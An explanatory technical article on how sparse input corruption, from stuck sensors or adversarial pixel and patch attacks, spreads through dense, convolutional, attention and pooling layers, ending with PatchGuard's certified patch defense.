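# Sparse input corruption in neural networks: how architecture decides whether a fault stays local

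## Sparse corruption and what it means for a fault to stay local

Sparse corruption is a change to a small number of a neural network's input values, possibly by a large amount each. A dead sensor in a factory produces it, and so does an attacker who alters a few pixels in a photograph. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers inside the network are called its features. Whether a fault in one input disturbs a few features or all of them depends first on the wiring, meaning which inputs each output of a layer uses. The weights learned in training then determine how strong the disturbance is. Statisticians call these faults cellwise outliers, engineers call them sensor faults, and security researchers call them sparse adversarial attacks when someone alters the inputs on purpose to make a model err.

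### A stuck sensor among 862

Detectors on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area record the share of time that vehicles occupy a lane. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) uses 862 of these hourly series to test forecasting models. A model takes the last 96 hours of readings from every sensor and predicts the next 96 hours for each. The paper formally defines a stuck sensor as one that repeats its last valid reading for as long as the fault lasts. If one sensor freezes at night at an occupancy of 2%, the input still shows 2%, a normal reading in itself, during the morning rush, when the true figure might be 15%.

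The input holds 96 × 862 = 82,752 numbers, and the stuck sensor can spoil at most 95 of them, about 0.1%. How many forecasts it can spoil depends on the model. A channel-independent forecaster predicts each sensor from that sensor's own history, so the fault can reach only the stuck sensor's 96 forecast values. A channel-dependent forecaster combines sensors. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design that turns each sensor's history into a vector, pools all the vectors into a shared one, and attaches the shared vector to every sensor's own. Before pooling, only the stuck sensor's vector is wrong. After pooling, the fault can reach every feature and all 82,752 forecast values, including those for working sensors.

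### The corruption model

The clean input x is a list of n numbers, and the network receives x + d. The vector d is the corruption, and its support S is the set of positions where d is not zero. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) starts from the same additive model. Corruption is sparse when S has few members compared with n, and an l0 budget of k means that S has at most k members.

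The additive form covers most faults. If a faulty sensor replaces the true value x_i with some other value z_i, then d_i = z_i − x_i. If it multiplies the true value by 1 + e_i, as a sensor with a drifting gain does, then d_i = x_i e_i. In both cases d depends on the clean input. For example, the stuck freeway sensor has d_i = 0 whenever the true occupancy is 2%, and a nonzero d_i at any other occupancy.

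For images, researchers usually count changed pixels. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so a budget of k pixels allows changes to 3k input values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which develops an attack of this type, describes each corruption as two separate choices, which pixels to change and what values to give them.

Corruptions with the same budget can pose very different problems, partly depending on whether chance or an attacker picks the support. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, a review of the statistical work, describe a random model in which each entry independently has a probability ε of being replaced by an arbitrary value. The chance that an input of n entries contains at least one bad entry is then 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 5%, this is 51% for 14 entries and 97% for 70. With ε = 0.1%, it is 58% for 862 sensors,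 so a large sensor network will often have at least one fault. An attacker, by contrast, tailors both the support and the values to the model. There are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels from a 32 by 32 image, and a model that tolerates nearly all of them still fails if the attacker finds one that it does not tolerate. Windmann and colleagues exclude attacks from their benchmark because an attack follows from a particular model's objective, whereas a sensor fault follows a mechanism that is the same for every model.

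The shape of the support matters too. Faults with a common cause tend to cluster. For example, a power cut can take out a block of neighbouring sensors, and a sticker on a road sign covers adjacent pixels. Patch corruption is corruption whose changed pixels form one contiguous block. If an operation computes each output from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of pixels, nine corrupted pixels scattered far apart affect nine outputs each, or 81 in total. Packed into a 3 by 3 block, they affect only 25 outputs because their neighbourhoods overlap. But the output at the centre of that region then depends only on corrupted pixels, and the four outputs that share a side with it each depend on six corrupted pixels out of nine.

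A wrong value also differs from a missing one. When a sensor stops transmitting, the monitoring system usually detects this, and Shabanpour and colleagues assume that the forecaster gets a list of the failed sensors. Such a list makes the task much easier. Hubert and colleagues point out that if a statistician knew which entries were bad, the problem would reduce to ordinary estimation with missing data. The stuck sensor goes on sending plausible numbers, so the forecaster gets no such list. In practice, a missing value can also become a wrong one. Most networks cannot accept a blank, so the system fills the gap with the sensor's long-run average or its last reading. The network then receives a wrong value unless a marker for "missing" accompanies the filler.

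Sparse corruption models also differ in how large each change can be. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) adopts the unbounded case, in which an adversary with budget k may change each chosen coordinate by any amount. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), a pixel's colour value can change by at most 1, but that still allows a jump from black to white. The bound matters when a network averages its inputs. A single error moves the mean of 1,000 inputs by a thousandth of the error's size, which is harmless if the error is below 10, but an unbounded error can move the mean by any amount.

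### Why the usual limits describe a different threat

Most research on adversarial robustness limits the corruption with a norm, a single number for the size of d. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. None measures how many coordinates changed. *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2019) gives an example with three vectors that have the same Euclidean length because they are rotations of one another.

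| Corruption d | Coordinates changed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Effective support | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (√50, √50, 0, 0) | 2 | 14.1 | 10 | 7.1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

An l2 limit of 10 admits all three and does not distinguish between them. An l-infinity limit of 5 admits only (5, 5, 5, 5) and rules out the single broken sensor, the case of interest here. An l1 limit caps the total, but Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) stress in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that it does not determine how an attacker distributes that total over the coordinates.

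The last two columns measure concentration directly. Shirian and colleagues define effective support as the squared l1 norm divided by the squared l2 norm. One of the two measures used in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) is the Hoyer measure, which runs from 0, when all coordinates change equally, to 1, when exactly one changes. Effective support and the Hoyer measure both account for the relative sizes of the changes, while a plain count treats a trivial change as equal to a huge one. For example, (10, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) has four changed coordinates but an effective support of almost exactly 1. The same formulas apply to changes in a network's features, where a plain count is even less helpful because a fault often moves every feature at least a little.

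For images, the gap between the limits is wide. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common l-infinity limit that leaves the picture looking much the same, produces a change with an l2 length of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white produces a change of almost the same l2 length, 1.73, but exceeds the l-infinity limit by a factor of 32. A larger l2 limit does not solve the problem. Repainting twenty pixels can produce a change of length 7.7, and a model that withstood every change of that length would also have to withstand dense changes far stronger than any the sparse threat includes.

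The set of allowed corruptions also has gaps. With a budget of one coordinate, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (5, 5), is not. Some methods look for the worst corruption by taking small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. These methods suit a ball without gaps, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes that they have no direct counterpart here. Protection under one limit also need not carry over to another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that in general no single decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches its answer, is optimal for all norms.

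### Which outputs depend on which inputs

The fan-in of a unit is the number of inputs that feed it directly. The receptive field of a feature is the region of the original input that can influence it through all the layers in between. In the first layer, the receptive field consists of the inputs that the fan-in counts, but deeper in the network it can be much larger. Because both terms trace back from a feature to its inputs, while a fault spreads forward, Altinses and Schwung also use S_i, the set of a layer's outputs that input i reaches.

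In a dense layer, also called fully connected, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs: y_j = W_j1 x_1 + … + W_jn x_n, plus a constant. The fan-in is therefore n, and S_i contains every output. For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs can have weights that are all ½ or −½, arranged so that the weight matrix is a rotation or reflection and the weight from the first input to each output is ½. The corruption (10, 0, 0, 0) in the input then becomes (5, 5, 5, 5) in the output. Its Euclidean length is unchanged, but it now affects all four features.

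A convolution slides one set of weights, the kernel, along the input and computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs. If the kernel covers K positions, each input position affects at most K output positions. This locality holds only along the directions in which the kernel slides. A convolution that slides over time and treats sensors as channels usually sums over all channels at every step. A faulty reading then affects only outputs at nearby time steps, but at those steps it can affect the outputs for all sensors, however far away they are on the road.

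Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer architecture. Its input is a set of tokens, vectors that each represent one image patch, one piece of text or one stretch of a sensor's history. Each output is a weighted average of all the tokens after a linear map, with weights computed by comparing the tokens with one another. Every output therefore depends on every token, unless the designer blocks some pairs. Unlike a dense layer, attention recomputes its weights for each input, so a corrupted token can change the weights of the other tokens as well as its own contribution to the average. If a forecaster applies attention to each sensor's history separately, attention can spread a fault across hours but not to other sensors.

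An all-MLP mixer replaces attention with small dense networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that alternate between two steps. The first mixes each feature across tokens, and the second mixes the features within each token. An error in one feature of one token reaches that feature in every token after the first step, and can reach every feature of every token after the second. The mixer connects tokens as completely as attention does, but its weights stay fixed after training.

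These dependencies show where a fault can spread, but not how large it will be when it arrives. A weight or attention weight near zero can stop a fault in practice, even where the architecture allows it to spread.

### Correct outputs and faults that leave a trace

A designer who expects faulty inputs may want the output to stay correct. The designer may also want to detect the fault and identify which input is faulty (fault isolation). This requires a change in the features that is large compared with their normal variation and concentrated enough to show which input caused it. Altinses and Schwung connect the two aims to opposite kinds of wiring, with local layers for detection and mixing layers for correction.

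Neither property implies the other. Take 1,000 sensors that normally read about 5, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and let sensor 7 read 10 too high. Here are two tiny networks with features h and output y:

- h = (x_1 + … + x_1000) / 1000, and y is "yes" if h is above 0
- h_i = x_i for every sensor, and y is the largest h_i

With the average, h moves from about 5.00 to 5.01 and the answer stays "yes". But the average normally varies by about 0.03, so a shift of 0.01 is too small to detect, and no later step could recover from h which sensor failed. This is the simplest form of dilution. With the copied features, the output jumps from about 8 to about 15, which is badly wrong, but h_7 is ten standard deviations from its usual value and identifies the broken sensor. If the second network used the median instead of the maximum, its output would stay close to correct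 and h_7 would still identify the sensor. The first network's answer stays correct only because the size of the error is bounded. An error of −10,000 in sensor 7 would pull the average down to −5 and change the "yes" to a "no".

A detector can miss a fault even when the fault is confined to one place. In a table of car data that Hubert and colleagues use to illustrate this, one car has an acceleration time of 0 seconds, which is impossible for any car. The width listed for the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable among cars in general and looks too small only beside the car's top speed and acceleration. The reading from the freeway sensor stuck at 2% also looks wrong only in context. Copying the sensor's readings into a feature of their own keeps the fault in one place, but a detector that looks at a single hour needs the readings of nearby sensors to tell that 2% is wrong.

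## One corrupted input passing through a dense layer and a convolution

Altinses and Schwung argue for local layers in fault detection by calculating how a dense layer and a convolution, both with random weights, respond to the same sparse corruption. They compare the output energy, the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. Their formulas for the two layers are correct, but Theorem 3.5, which uses them to compare the layers, fails under its own condition that the weights of both layers have equal variance. However, networks normally start training with smaller weights in layers with larger fan-in, and with such weights the convolution does concentrate a fault far more than the dense layer.

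### The energy formulas

Suppose that each weight W_ji of a dense layer is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance s². A corruption d changes output j by W_j1 d_1 + … + W_jn d_n, and its energy there is the square of this sum. The square contains terms such as W_j1² d_1², which average s² d_1² over many draws of the weights. It also contains cross terms such as 2 W_j1 W_j2 d_1 d_2, which average zero because the two weights are independent and have mean zero. The expected energy of each output is therefore s²(d_1² + … + d_n²), or s²|d|², where |d| is the Euclidean length of the corruption. With M outputs, the expected total is

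M s² |d|².

This is Lemma 3.1. In a convolution, input i adds s² d_i² only to the outputs in S_i, those that it reaches. If |S_i| is the number of these outputs, the expected total is

s² (|S_1| d_1² + … + |S_n| d_n²),

which is Lemma 3.2. For a kernel that covers K positions and moves one position at a time, |S_i| equals K except near the edges.

Altinses and Schwung treat all the weights of the convolution as independent, but a real convolution reuses the same K weights at every position. The formula still holds because, within any one output, each input in the window is multiplied by a different kernel weight, so the cross terms still average to zero. Reuse does make the errors at different outputs depend on one another. If a single input is wrong by d, the errors in the K affected outputs are d times the K kernel weights, in reverse order.

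Lemmas 3.3 and 3.4 cover sensors with a gain error once x_i e_i replaces d_i. The energy of such a fault depends strongly on the true value. If the gain is 10% too high, a true value of 50 is off by 5 and a true value of 2 is off by 0.2. The first error has 625 times the energy of the second, but the wiring affects both in the same way.

A network usually applies an activation function after either type of layer, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The ReLU acts on each output separately, so it can erase part of a fault but cannot spread it to other outputs.

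### Equal variance reverses the comparison

When a single input is corrupted, the average energy per affected output is s² d² in both layers, because the dense layer spreads M s² d² over M outputs and the convolution spreads K s² d² over K. In Theorem 3.5, Altinses and Schwung conclude that this average is at least as large in the convolution as in the dense layer, given equal weight variance and corruption sizes that are "distributed appropriately". They argue that the convolution has far fewer affected outputs to divide by, but for a single corrupted input its total energy is smaller by the same factor.

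If two inputs each have an error of size 1 and are too far apart for any window to cover both, the inequality reverses. Every dense output depends on both errors and has an expected energy of 2s², while each affected convolution output depends on only one error and has an expected energy of s².

This holds whatever the sizes of the corruptions. A dense output receives energy from every corrupted input, while a convolution output receives it only from those inside its window. At equal variance, a convolution output therefore receives at most as much energy as a dense output, and the two are equal only when the window contains every corrupted input.

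### Weights scaled by fan-in

Equal variance is an unusual choice for layers with very different fan-in. A sum of 1,024 random terms is typically much larger than a sum of nine, so weights of equal variance would give the two layers features of very different sizes. To prevent this, designers make the initial weights smaller as fan-in grows. By default, the PyTorch library draws the weights of both dense and convolutional layers uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the fan-in, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). He initialisation, a common scheme for networks with ReLUs, uses a variance of 2/n. The constant doesn't affect the comparison as long as both layers share it. Altinses and Schwung say their analysis applies to He initialisation, but under that scheme the two layers have equal variance only if they have equal fan-in.

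Suppose a greyscale image has 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 1,024, and both layers produce 1,024 outputs. The convolution has a 3 by 3 kernel, so K = 9. The weight variance is 1/fan-in, which is 1/1,024 for the dense layer and 1/9 for the convolution. If one pixel away from the edge is wrong by d, the expected total energy is 1,024 × d²/1,024 = d² in the dense layer and 9 × d²/9 = d² in the convolution. Each affected output has an expected energy of d²/1,024 in the dense layer and d²/9 in the convolution, about 114 times as much. The typical change in an affected output is therefore roughly d/32 in the dense layer, compared with d/3 in the convolution.

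The table extends the example to several corrupted pixels, each wrong by 1. It gives the average expected energy per affected output, first for equal variance s² and then for variance 1/fan-in.

| Corrupted pixels | Outputs affected in the convolution | Equal variance: dense | Equal variance: convolution | 1/fan-in: dense | 1/fan-in: convolution | Ratio under 1/fan-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
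| 1 | 9 | s² | s² | 0.001 | 0.111 | 114 |
| 2, far apart | 18 | 2s² | s² | 0.002 | 0.111 | 57 |
| 9, far apart | 81 | 9s² | s² | 0.009 | 0.111 | 13 |
| 9, in a 3 by 3 block | 25 | 9s² | 3.24s² | 0.009 | 0.36 | 41 |

The convolution's advantage shrinks as scattered errors increase, because each new error adds energy to every dense output but affects a new set of outputs in the convolution. At about 114 scattered pixels, almost every convolution output is affected and the ratio falls to 1. A patch of errors preserves more of the advantage because its errors fall on the same outputs.

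The ratios in the last column do not depend on the variance of the initial weights. Dilution depends on the size of a change relative to the feature's normal variation, and larger weights increase both. If each clean pixel varies with a standard deviation of 1, the average variance of a clean feature is 1,024 times the weight variance in the dense layer and 9 times the weight variance in the convolution. Dividing the fault's energy by these figures gives d²/1,024 and d²/9 for one corrupted pixel. An error of d = 10 typically moves a dense feature by 0.3 standard deviations and an affected feature of the convolution by 3.3. Theorem 3.5 goes wrong because it compares absolute changes. The relative change fits the intuition behind the theorem, although it describes one feature at a time and a detector may combine many.

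Most convolutions have several channels, and every output channel depends on every input channel. Suppose the image has 64 channels and the convolution outputs 64. The fan-in is now 9 × 64 = 576, and one wrong value reaches 576 outputs, adding an expected error energy of d²/576 to each. A dense layer between the same two arrays would have a fan-in of 65,536. The ratio of the fan-ins is again 114, since the number of channels cancels.

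A fault that is more conspicuous inside a network does not necessarily change the output more. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended this kind of calculation to whole networks with ReLUs and He initialisation. They proved that the Euclidean length of an output's gradient, the vector of its sensitivities to all the inputs, is the same for a broad class of wiring patterns that includes dense and convolutional networks. If all n inputs have equivalent sets of paths to the output, the sensitivity to any one of them is proportional to 1/√n. So at the start of training, a small error in one of 1,024 pixels changes the final scores about equally in both types of network, even though it changes every feature in the first layer of the dense network and only one in a hundred in that of the convolutional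 network.

### The latent error maps

Altinses and Schwung looked for this contrast in trained encoders, networks that turn raw data into a shorter list of numbers called latent features. Their data pair camera images of industrial robots with motion sensor readings. They inserted localised block faults into the inputs, subtracted the clean latent features from the faulty ones, and plotted the size of each feature's difference across 150 test samples.

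In the map for the sensor encoder, which the paper describes as dense, a single fault changed nearly every latent feature. The histogram of the changes has a broad hump away from zero. In the map for the camera encoder, which is convolutional, blocks of changed features alternate with large unchanged areas. Its histogram has a sharp peak at zero and a long tail.

The maps do not fully confirm both lemmas, although Altinses and Schwung take these results as confirmation. The lemmas are about how much energy arrived, and the maps show where the fault went. The unchanged areas in the camera map follow from the wiring and would appear with any weights, random or trained.

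The comparison also changes both the type of layer and the type of data. A camera image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, so a block fault can occupy a tiny part of it. A vector of motion readings is far shorter, so a fault in one reading affects a larger share of the input even before the first layer.

The sensor encoder's architecture is also unclear. The results describe it as dense, but the section on the experimental set-up describes a one-dimensional convolution, chosen to preserve locality, with five layers and a kernel of size 3. If the second description is right, the map of widespread change came from a convolution. This could happen because five such layers let one reading affect up to 11 positions, which may be most of a short vector.

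The experiment also did not test whether locality helps detection. Testing that would require encoding the same data with both types of layer and training the same detector on each. The maps are good evidence that a convolutional image encoder can keep a fault local after training, but weak evidence about dense layers.

### Units that each read a few random inputs

A layer can have a small fan-in without being a convolution. In the cerebellum and the mushroom body, a learning centre in insect brains, each cell of a large layer receives signals from a few input cells, in a pattern that looks roughly random. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) models such circuits as a layer of units that each receive a small random subset of the inputs. The weights into these units are random and fixed, and only the final layer is trained.

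If each unit reads q of n inputs chosen at random, the chance that it reads one particular corrupted input is q/n. With q = 9 and n = 1,024, a single error reaches on average nine of 1,024 units, the same number as in the convolution above. Because random wiring does not depend on position, nine corrupted pixels affect about 78 units on average whether they are scattered or adjacent. In the convolution, they affect 81 outputs if scattered and 25 if adjacent.

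Harris argues that the untouched units also keep the output stable. The output f is a weighted sum of the features, with learned weights α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in f is at most |α| times the Euclidean length of the change in the features. Harris reasons that this length is small if few features change, so the network should withstand large errors, and even attacks, that affect few inputs.

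This reasoning works only if there is a limit on how far each feature can move. If every feature stays between −1 and 1, an affected feature changes by at most 2. The feature vector then moves a Euclidean distance of at most 6 if nine features are affected, compared with at most 64 if all 1,024 are. The step and sign functions in Harris's worked examples have such a limit, but a ReLU does not. Low fan-in limits only the number of affected features, so with ReLUs one very large error can pass through a single unit and change the output by any amount.

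A small regression test gives the idea some support. Harris generated data from a linear rule and replaced 3% of the inputs with noise six times as large as the normal variation. The printed formula leaves open whether the noise replaced single values or all the values of a data point. The scores are shares of variance explained on test data:

| Method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with a Huber loss, which reduces the influence of large residuals | 0.39 |
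| Ordinary linear regression | 0.45 |
| Kernel regression equivalent to units with one input each | 0.61 |
| Linear regression after trimming outliers | 0.69 |

Linear regression on the clean data would score 1. The units with one input each did better than ordinary regression but worse than trimming the outliers. Harris did not include an equivalent network with fully connected units, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from sparse wiring. A separate comparison of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues with and without noise fits the argument more closely. This matrix records the network's measure of similarity between data points. Its eigenvalues hardly changed when Harris made rare errors larger, but grew when he made errors more frequent.

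### From random weights to trained ones

Training doesn't change which units are connected, so the limits on where a fault can spread hold for every trained network. The energy formulas are less certain to hold, because they average over random weights and a trained network has one particular set.

For a single fault, part of Lemma 3.1 still holds as an average over inputs. If input i of a dense layer is wrong by d, the output energy is d² times the sum of the squared weights leaving input i. Averaged over all n inputs, this is exactly M d² times the mean squared weight, for any weights. The lemma therefore gives the correct average when every sensor is equally likely to be the faulty one. It gives no guarantee for a particular sensor, and an attacker can pick the input with the largest outgoing weights.

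Some trained matrices depart further from random ones than others, even within a single model. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) computed the singular values of weight matrices in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. For a large n × n matrix of independent weights with variance 1/n, random matrix theory puts these factors between 0 and 2, so the matrix can at most roughly double the length of a corruption. The attention output matrices stayed close to this prediction, but the query matrices, which help set the attention weights, had factors well above the predicted range.

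These strongly amplified directions tended to line up with directions along which the layer's normal inputs vary. This suggests that training mainly teaches the layer to amplify patterns in the data, and an error in a single coordinate may barely resemble such a pattern. If a direction spreads evenly over 768 coordinates, only 1/√768, or 3.6%, of a single-coordinate error's length lies along it. But if a direction is concentrated on a few coordinates, the layer would amplify errors in those coordinates almost fully.

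A trained dense layer may not spread the effect of a corrupted input evenly across its units. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to tell finely textured artificial images from coarser ones. The images were 28 by 28 pixels, and the network classified them with more than 98% accuracy. About half of the units developed sizeable weights only in a small region of the image, and together these regions covered the whole image. The other half developed wave-like patterns of weights across the full image. A corrupted pixel would barely affect most of the localised units, even though they are connected to it, but it could still affect many of the wave-like ones.

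The localised units appeared only when the images had sharp edges. On blurrier images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, every unit had widely spread weights. Ingrosso and Goldt also note that earlier fully connected classifiers had failed to learn this structure without specially designed training penalties. Dense layers can therefore become local, but they do not do so reliably.

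Trained convolutions also depart from the random model. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) studied trained image networks whose filters each process one channel. Most filters had their largest weights near the centre, and neighbouring weights tended to be similar. A single bad pixel therefore tends to affect the output most at its own position, so the fault is even more concentrated than the equal shares of d²/9 suggest.

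For patch corruption, correlation between neighbouring weights also matters, because the cross terms no longer average to zero. Suppose an output reads two adjacent pixels, both wrong by d, through weights with a correlation of 0.5. The expected energy is 3s²d² instead of the 2s²d² given by Lemma 3.2. If one pixel is too bright by d and the other too dark by d, the expected energy is only s²d². A uniform sticker would therefore disturb such a filter more than speckled noise of the same strength. Altinses and Schwung acknowledge that correlated weights can increase or decrease the energy, but they do not say by how much.

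Some evidence suggests that the random-weight scaling outlasts training in whole networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that their assumptions about the weights no longer hold after training, and they tested their conclusions separately by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, at the original size and enlarged up to 256 by 256. The summed sensitivity of the network's error to all its input values still grew in proportion to √n, so the average sensitivity to one value shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as it does with random weights. Strong adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images, weakened and eventually removed this pattern. The networks were all convolutional, so the test does not show that trained dense and convolutional networks remain equally sensitive. It also measured averages for small changes,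 whereas a sparse corruption can be a large change to the few inputs with the most influence.

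## How depth and pooling spread a fault in convolutional networks

One convolution keeps a corrupted pixel's effect within a small neighbourhood. Each further convolution widens that neighbourhood, and most image classifiers finish by averaging over the whole image. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, a single bad pixel can influence every feature in the last layer. Researchers who want provable protection against corrupted patches either limit how much of the image can influence each feature or cover part of the image before the network processes it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first method has reduced convolutional networks' accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 20 percentage points. The second reduces it by only a few points but needs far more computation.

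### How the receptive field grows

Two numbers describe locality at any depth. One is the width r of the receptive field, and the other is the spacing s, the distance in input pixels between the centres of neighbouring receptive fields. At the input, both equal 1. Suppose a layer has a kernel w positions wide and a stride of t, which means that it computes an output only at every t-th position. It changes the two numbers as follows:

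- new r = r + (w − 1) × s
- new s = s × t

*Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) describes an ImageNet classifier that illustrates the recursion. Only four of the classifier's stages have kernels wider than one pixel, and the other stages leave both numbers unchanged.

| Stage | Kernel width | Stride | r afterwards | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
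| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 4 |

All four kernels have the same width, but the first adds 2 pixels to the receptive field and the last adds 8, because neighbouring features are 4 pixels apart by then. Without strides, the field grows by a fixed amount per layer. Each stride of 2 doubles the amount that every later layer adds.

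*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "projective field" for the set of units that one unit feeds (S_i earlier). It uses "effective receptive field" for the whole region that can influence a unit, which most other researchers call the theoretical receptive field.

### Most of the influence stays near the centre

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) gave "effective receptive field" its usual meaning in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, first presented in 2016. They measured a pixel's influence on a feature by the derivative, the change in the feature per unit of change in the pixel, and defined the effective receptive field as the region where this influence is not negligible.

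The influence is uneven because a central pixel has more routes to the feature than a pixel at the edge. With two layers of width 3 and all weights equal to 1, the five pixels in a one-dimensional field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. For n such layers, the theoretical field is 2n + 1 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the curve is only √(2n/3). The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows linearly.

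With random weights, the variance of the derivative follows the same curve, so the curve also describes how a fault's expected energy spreads. After 20 layers, one corrupted pixel can affect 41 × 41 features, but about 92% of the expected energy falls on the central 15 × 15, or 13% of those features.

This calculation assumes a network without activation functions. In simulations with ReLUs, Luo and colleagues found nearly the same shape, and the effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides widened the effective field, and skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, narrowed it. Training also widened the field in the deep networks they examined, so a network loses some of its initial locality as it learns.

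The effective receptive field helps predict what a typical small fault does, but it cannot support a guarantee, because a patch can make large changes. A proof must therefore count every feature whose theoretical receptive field overlaps the patch, including those the patch would normally barely affect.

### Operations that end locality in one step

Some common operations connect every position to every other, even in a network with small kernels. Global average pooling, the usual last step before classification, replaces each channel's feature map with its mean, so an error at any position changes the pooled value.

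Some networks also normalise each channel over the image by subtracting its mean over all positions and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a channel has 56 × 56 positions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault changes one feature to 100. The mean rises to 0.03, but the standard deviation roughly doubles, so normalisation roughly halves nearly all the remaining features in the channel. Batch normalisation avoids this after training because it uses stored averages of these statistics instead of recomputing them for each image.

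Channel-gating blocks, such as squeeze-and-excitation, average each channel over the image, pass the averages through a small dense network, and multiply each channel by its resulting weight. A fault in one corner of the image can therefore strengthen or weaken a channel at every position.

A defence can act just before the final pooling step, because the features there may still be local. The final classifier is linear, so it can score each position separately, and the average of these local scores equals the network's usual output. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) used these scores to examine attacks on ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, but the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the images. The patches also tended to produce extremely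 large local scores for a wrong class, and a few such scores can outweigh many correct ones in an average.

### Counting the features that a patch can touch

How many features can a patch of width p touch? Along one side of the image, a receptive field of width r overlaps the patch if its left edge lies at one of p + r − 1 consecutive pixel positions. Neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, so the number of affected features per side is at most

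⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues use this formula for BagNet-17, which has r = 17 and s = 8. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 in which most 3 by 3 kernels shrink to 1 by 1. Brendel and Bethge designed it to make classifications easier to interpret.

A 31-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. In BagNet-17 it touches at most ⌈47/8⌉ = 6 features per side, or 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 features. For ResNet-50, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues give r = 483, and the network halves the resolution five times, so s = 32. The formula gives ⌈513/32⌉ = 17 features per side, but the final map is only 7 × 7, so the patch can touch all 49 features. The version of ResNet-50 in the torchvision library places its strides differently, which reduces r to 427, but a 31-pixel patch still overlaps every feature's receptive field.

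BagNet's small count of affected features depends on the corrupted pixels forming a contiguous patch. One pixel can affect at most 3 × 3 features, but 81 pixels spaced on a regular 9 × 9 grid can affect all 676. Those 81 pixels make up 0.16% of the image, less than a tenth of the patch's area.

### PatchGuard

PatchGuard replaces the final average with a procedure that tolerates a small block of arbitrary features. For BagNet-17 and a 31-pixel patch, it works as follows:

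1. Compute a score for every class at each of the 676 positions.
2. Set negative scores to 0, so that a corrupted feature cannot subtract from the true class.
3. For each class separately, find the 6 by 6 window with the highest total score and remove it.
4. Add up the remaining scores and choose the class with the highest total.

The proof compares the most a wrong class can gain with the most the true class can lose. For a wrong class, let t be the total score outside the attacked window and e the total inside it. Step 3 removes the window with the highest total. The attacked window is one of the candidates, so this step removes at least e, and at most t + e − e = t remains, however large the attacker makes e.

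At worst, the attacker reduces every true-class score in the attacked window to 0. Step 3 then removes the highest-scoring remaining window, so the true class loses at most two windows. Suppose "dog" has a total of 100 on the clean image, with at most 12 in any window, and "cat" has a total of 40. After any attack, "dog" still has at least 76 and "cat" has at most 40.

The certification procedure makes this comparison for each of the 441 possible windows and for every wrong class. If the true class wins every comparison, no patch of that size can change the prediction, whatever its content or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the procedure certifies. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

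On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard reached 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). Without a defense, BagNet-17 reached 56.5% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.1%. Small receptive fields therefore account for most of the drop in clean accuracy from ResNet-50, and masking accounts for only about two points. On the easier ImageNette, PatchGuard reached 86.7% certified accuracy and 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 99.6% clean accuracy for ResNet-50.

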